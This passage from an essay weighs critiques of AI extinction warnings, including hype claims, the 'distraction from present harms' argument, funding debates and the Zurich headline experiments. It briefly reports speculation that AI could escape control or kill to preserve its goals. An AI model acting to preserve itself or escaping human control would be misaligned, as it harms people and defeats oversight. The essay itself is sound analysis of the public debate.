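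Marcus attacks doomers and rejects their warnings of extinction, but he still considers AI dangerous. On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump, he argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the companies could not be left to police themselves. A week later, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he warned that AI will lead to deaths and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

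### Ball: a story the industry imposed

Philip Ball, a science writer, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but he disputes the assumption that people who build AI must know best where it is heading. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argues that the public has "been groomed for years" to react to such people with awe. The industry, he says, drew on old stories about intelligent machines, promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and presented technical progress as almost a law of nature. It did so with such success that its leaders now seem to believe the myth. On this view, people who debate whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent have already conceded too much.

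Ball's own article contains the best reply. He describes Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's repeated warnings as earlier versions of the same story, and neither Bostrom nor Hawking was selling AI. If outsiders worked out the argument first, the industry can't have imposed it by inventing it, and a critic still has to explain what is wrong with Bostrom's reasoning.

Ball could answer that he is talking about who gets heard. He asks why Coxon's posts had such an impact when they contained nothing new, and the most likely reason is that Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. That supports Ball's complaint about misplaced authority. He is also right that reporters should have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10 per cent. But the industry is divided. Huang and LeCun both work in it, and both have told the public that there is no need to fear extinction.

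### Tangermann on a sceptic with chips to sell

Tangermann (2026) covers Huang's denial in a fourth article, *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030*, published on 21 September. Huang told CBS News that the chance of the world ending by 2030 was zero and called it "irresponsible" to scare people. He therefore criticizes the warnings as mistaken and harmful, but in the remarks Tangermann quotes, he doesn't accuse Coxon of lying or of trying to sell anything.

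Tangermann raises self-interest as a reason to doubt Huang, who is sceptical of the warnings. He advises readers to take Huang's view "with an enormous grain of salt" because Huang is so heavily invested in sales of AI infrastructure. He still finds the view "moderately soothing", then turns to other concerns about AI, from autonomous weapons to pollution. He is right to mention Huang's interest, but he gives readers no argument from Huang that they could judge on its merits.

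Tangermann writes less about motives in his other signed articles. He treats Coxon's fear as real, and his doubts about the predictions of Soares and Torres are the closest he comes to LeCun's kind of criticism, though they are much milder.

The Huang article contains two relevant errors. Tangermann attributes the estimate of a more than ten per cent chance of AI "killing all humans" to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's. The headline credits Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, with a promise he did not make, and turns a forecast about the world into a joke about what he might do to it.

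## Warnings treated as a distraction from present harms

According to the distraction argument, extinction warnings use up some of the limited attention, money and lawmakers' time that would otherwise go to present harms. This could happen whatever the people giving the warnings stand to gain, and even if Hinton and Coxon are both sincere and right.

A critic who calls extinction warnings a distraction has to show that they take attention from present harms in particular, not just that they get a lot of it. An editor who runs a story about extinction might drop one about biased hiring software, but might equally drop one about football. A reader frightened by Coxon might also become more interested in the hiring software, since both stories are about companies that release AI without enough supervision.

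Some critics also say the distraction is deliberate. In a comment on the 2023 pause letter quoted by Techdirt, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". This charge is partly about motives, so it is closer to the hype reading. A 2023 essay in Noema does not discuss motives, but warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

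### The superintelligence letter in Futurism

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, published a short "Statement on Superintelligence". The signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Harrison Dupré reported it for Futurism in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*.

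She spends most of her thirteen paragraphs on the demand, the signatories and the institute's polling, in which about 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. In one paragraph she objects that the letter does not make clear that AI can "cause chaos" without becoming superintelligent. She writes that chatbots and image generators are already upending education, filling the web with misinformation and speeding up the spread of nonconsensual pornography. She adds that they are sending users into mental health crises that have ended in divorce, homelessness, jail, involuntary commitment and death.

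She criticizes the letter for what it leaves out. She doesn't claim that it took anything away from the people in her list, and she ends by approving of its central idea, that the public should have a say. Her list takes up only one of the article's thirteen paragraphs. But the article wouldn't exist without the letter, and some readers who clicked to see what Prince Harry had signed will have learned about people whose chatbot use ended in jail.

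An unsigned Futurism article from the same month, *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, shifts in a similar way near the end. After discussing at length machines that might kill to preserve their goals, the writer notes that it is easy to fixate on "Terminator" scenarios and moves on to Bengio's subtler worries about misinformation and manipulation.

Tangermann also mixes the two subjects, though less systematically. In the retirement article he turned from extinction to disinformation and AI psychosis. *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026) starts from a rumour in *The Spectator* about engineers who "worship" Claude. He recalls Sam Altman's 2023 phrase "magic intelligence in the sky", then brings in start-ups whose chatbots claim to channel God, including Bible Chat, which advertises more than 40 million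 Christian users. Unlike Harrison Dupré, who lists actual injuries, he names nobody whom the app has hurt, so the comparison works mainly as a joke about the industry's religious streak.

Tangermann's article on Coxon is more of a problem for the distraction reading, because it uses the Hugging Face break-in, which had already happened, to make the extinction warning believable. Without the break-in, Coxon's prediction that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" would sound much wilder. The present harm is evidence for the extinction warning, so the two don't compete for space in the article.

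### The case from money and law

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that the way some people reason about extinction inevitably makes it compete with present harms for attention. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A longtermist multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including people not yet born. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1 per cent chance of extinction counts as ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, so no present harm can match it. Loi and his colleagues accept that work on present and future risks could in theory support each other, but they think that in practice one framework "is designed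 to override the other".

This is a good objection to longtermism, but many extinction warnings don't depend on longtermism. In the interview that Futurism retold, Bengio told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. With roughly eight billion people alive today, that chance means 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gives no weight to future generations could agree with him. He said the same of AI destroying democracies, which is much closer to AlgorithmWatch's own concerns.

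Loi and colleagues argue that resources have gone to longtermist priorities. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research, as well as OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman systems and a British alignment project backed by governments and companies. As a political example, they cite Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the US Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy.

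The sums are large, but they don't show that anyone else lost funding. A funder that cares most about extinction might otherwise have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics rather than auditing welfare algorithms. Funders also kept supporting work on present harms during the first wave of warnings. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It might have given more without the CAIS statement, but nobody has shown that. Katz's placement shows that a funder had access to a senator's office, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections and privacy.

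Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the academic version of this argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 results in two databases. They found bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones. According to the critics they cite, the real problems include monopolies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and AI-supported policing of vulnerable groups.

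They also give examples of the warnings reaching people in power. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS statement's words about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models and made their developers liable for catastrophic harm.

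These examples show that politicians listened, but not that they then neglected present harms. California is a poor example of such neglect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after signing 17 other bills on generative AI in the preceding month, several of them about deepfakes. A year later he vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, but he objected that it might end up banning minors from using them altogether, not that the state should focus on bigger dangers.

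The paper's weakest example is its claim that close ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to US policy. Andreessen wrote a manifesto in favour of faster technological progress, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

### Hendrycks's reply

When the CAIS statement came out, Hendrycks answered the objection by saying that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and just as reckless to ignore them. Consistent with this, his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, lists propaganda, censorship and surveillance as dangers alongside engineered pandemics, and one of its proposed remedies is to hold developers liable for harms. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, such a rule could help the family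 of someone a chatbot had hurt as well as deter a catastrophe.

Others have made the same reply. Brauner and Chan wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023) that people should discuss both doomsday risks and present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) partly responds to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why we shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

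But Hendrycks's "can" shows only that a trade-off is avoidable, and one may still be happening. A government can regulate both hiring software and superintelligence, but a regulator with ten staff may still have to choose between them, and Hendrycks gives no reason to think it will choose well.

A more ambitious reply is that present harms make extinction more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how the social and political damage from existing AI could magnify other existential risks. Loi and his colleagues also sketch such a chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with existential threats without cooperation. If they are right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on present harms. But several links in the chain are uncertain,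 and they admit that it needs empirical research.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the distraction argument step by step. One step is the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper responds, as one could to Marcus, that ChatGPT came first and the investment it attracted then made people worry. Even if the talk did raise investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper does concede that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from those harms.

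### Testing the claim on readers

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

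They assigned participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

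The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and the third experiment. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of the existential headlines |
|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (1 to 5) | Up 0.18, statistically significant |
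| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction |
| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | Up 0.11, not significant |

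The correction allows for the number of hypotheses, since anyone who tests dozens will find some apparent effects by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the view that the warnings distract from present harms, and it didn't recur in the third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

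This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline displaces a reader's everyday worries. But participants read only five headlines on one occasion, rather than weeks of alarming news, and they came from an online panel in two countries. They also rated each risk separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and willingness to sign a petition, which are closer to a real choice, but in the article they test the distraction claim only on the ratings.

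Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones, a more cautious claim than the title of her paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, is less cautious and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### From concern to coverage and law

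That goes too far, because concern isn't scarce in the way newsroom space and legislative time are. A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but an editor has a fixed number of reporters, and a committee that spends its autumn on catastrophic risk can't spend the same hours on chatbots. Lawmakers may also respond to the people they meet rather than to what worries the public most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, reaches much the same view. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

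The evidence on institutions is limited and mixed. In early November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety. Three of its four discussions of risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only the fourth was about harm to society, such as damage to democracy and civil rights. That suggests present harms were being crowded out, but in the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

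There is even less evidence about newsrooms. Futurism did not stop covering chatbot harms. On 2 October 2026, less than four weeks after Coxon's post, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* on a paper that linked extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. To find out whether the site published fewer such stories than it would have without Coxon, someone would have to count them over several months and compare Futurism with outlets that mostly ignored him.

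Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before Coxon's post, which may have changed how people respond. But if they are right, people who want governments to prevent extinction might do better to talk about present harms.
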